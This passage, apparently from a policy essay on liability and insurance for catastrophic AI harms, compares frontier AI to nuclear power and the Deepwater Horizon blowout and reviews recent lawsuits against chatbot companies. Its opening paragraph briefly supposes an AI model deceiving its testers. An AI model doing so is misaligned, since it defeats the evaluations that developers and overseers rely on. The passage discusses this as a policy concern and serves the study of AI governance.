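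*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. The parallel is more useful for designing liability institutions than for pricing the risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown by separately measuring the failure rates of valves, pumps and generators. Nobody has a comparable list of parts to measure for an AI model that might be deceiving its testers.

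An AI version of INPO would also need a board that can act on a warning even if the founder objects. The nuclear industry founded INPO after the accident, when its leaders no longer needed convincing, but a developer that dismisses misalignment would have to accept inspectors before an accident.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven people and destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion. BP was able to pay, so its incentive to avoid liability wasn't weakened by a lack of money. A federal law at the time capped some damages at $75 million, but the cap didn't apply to cleanup costs, and BP waived it.

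BP's 2009 plan for the well called an accidental spill "unlikely". On the day of the explosion, the company sent home a crew that was standing by to test the well's cement. The test would have cost about $128,000, plus perhaps another $500,000 for up to 12 hours of rig time. A company that expected to pay $65 billion for a blowout should have run the test if doing so would have reduced the chance of a blowout by even 1 in 100,000. Whether the test would have revealed the bad cement is disputed. That evening, a pressure test indicated that the well wasn't sealed, and the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading.

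This looks more like disbelief than a calculated gamble, but other explanations are possible. The engineers were behind schedule and over budget, and they wouldn't personally have paid the $65 billion. Some managers may have been counting on the cap. BP also insured itself, partly through a captive insurer that covered at most $700 million, so no outside insurer was in a position to object.

Deepwater Horizon shows that a company with ample assets, a known hazard and billions of dollars at stake can still neglect a cheap precaution. Blowouts had happened many times before, so BP had far better evidence of the danger than AI developers have of misalignment. But one disaster can't show that liability fails to deter, because nobody writes a report about a blowout that fear of a lawsuit prevented.

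### Too few losses to learn from

The strongest of these studies concern the most ordinary harms. Boomhower studied thousands of drillers, and Akey and Appel studied thousands of polluting plants. An insurer or a researcher could wait decades and learn very little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Suppose five AI developers each run a risk of causing a $10 billion disaster over the next ten years, and an insurer can't decide whether that risk is 2% or 0.4%. The chance that none of the five has a disaster is 90% if the risk is 2% and 98% if it is 0.4%. An insurer that started with even odds between the two figures would, after ten years without a disaster, favor the lower one by only 52 to 48. A developer who dismisses the risk would point to the same ten years as evidence that it was right.

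The insurer wouldn't even get ten comparable years. A reactor runs for decades, so ANI's inspectors can return to the same one and check whether the operator fixed the problems they found. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and each new model may be able to do things the last one couldn't, so a clean record for one model is weak evidence about the next.

After almost 70 years of covering reactors, insurers still aren't willing to cover a nuclear catastrophe in full. Trout notes that ANI's maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than it was in 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a European system that requires at least €700 million of private cover and adds at least €800 million from governments. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't expect insurers to offer $10 billion of cover for misalignment soon.

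### Lawsuits that AI companies have already faced

The clearest signs that lawsuits can change an AI developer's practice come from cases about teenagers' use of chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and introduced them by the end of September. The mother of a 14-year-old had filed a similar suit in October 2024 against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2025, the company said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

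The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they weren't the only pressure. Newspapers covered both deaths heavily, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. It is hard to say what the threat of damages added without a comparable company that faced the publicity but no lawsuit.

Both companies were also responding to a harm that had already happened to their own users and had a named victim. A developer that expects small incidents but no catastrophe would respond the same way. Its estimate of the $10 billion harm, which would fall on strangers and has no past victim, might not change.
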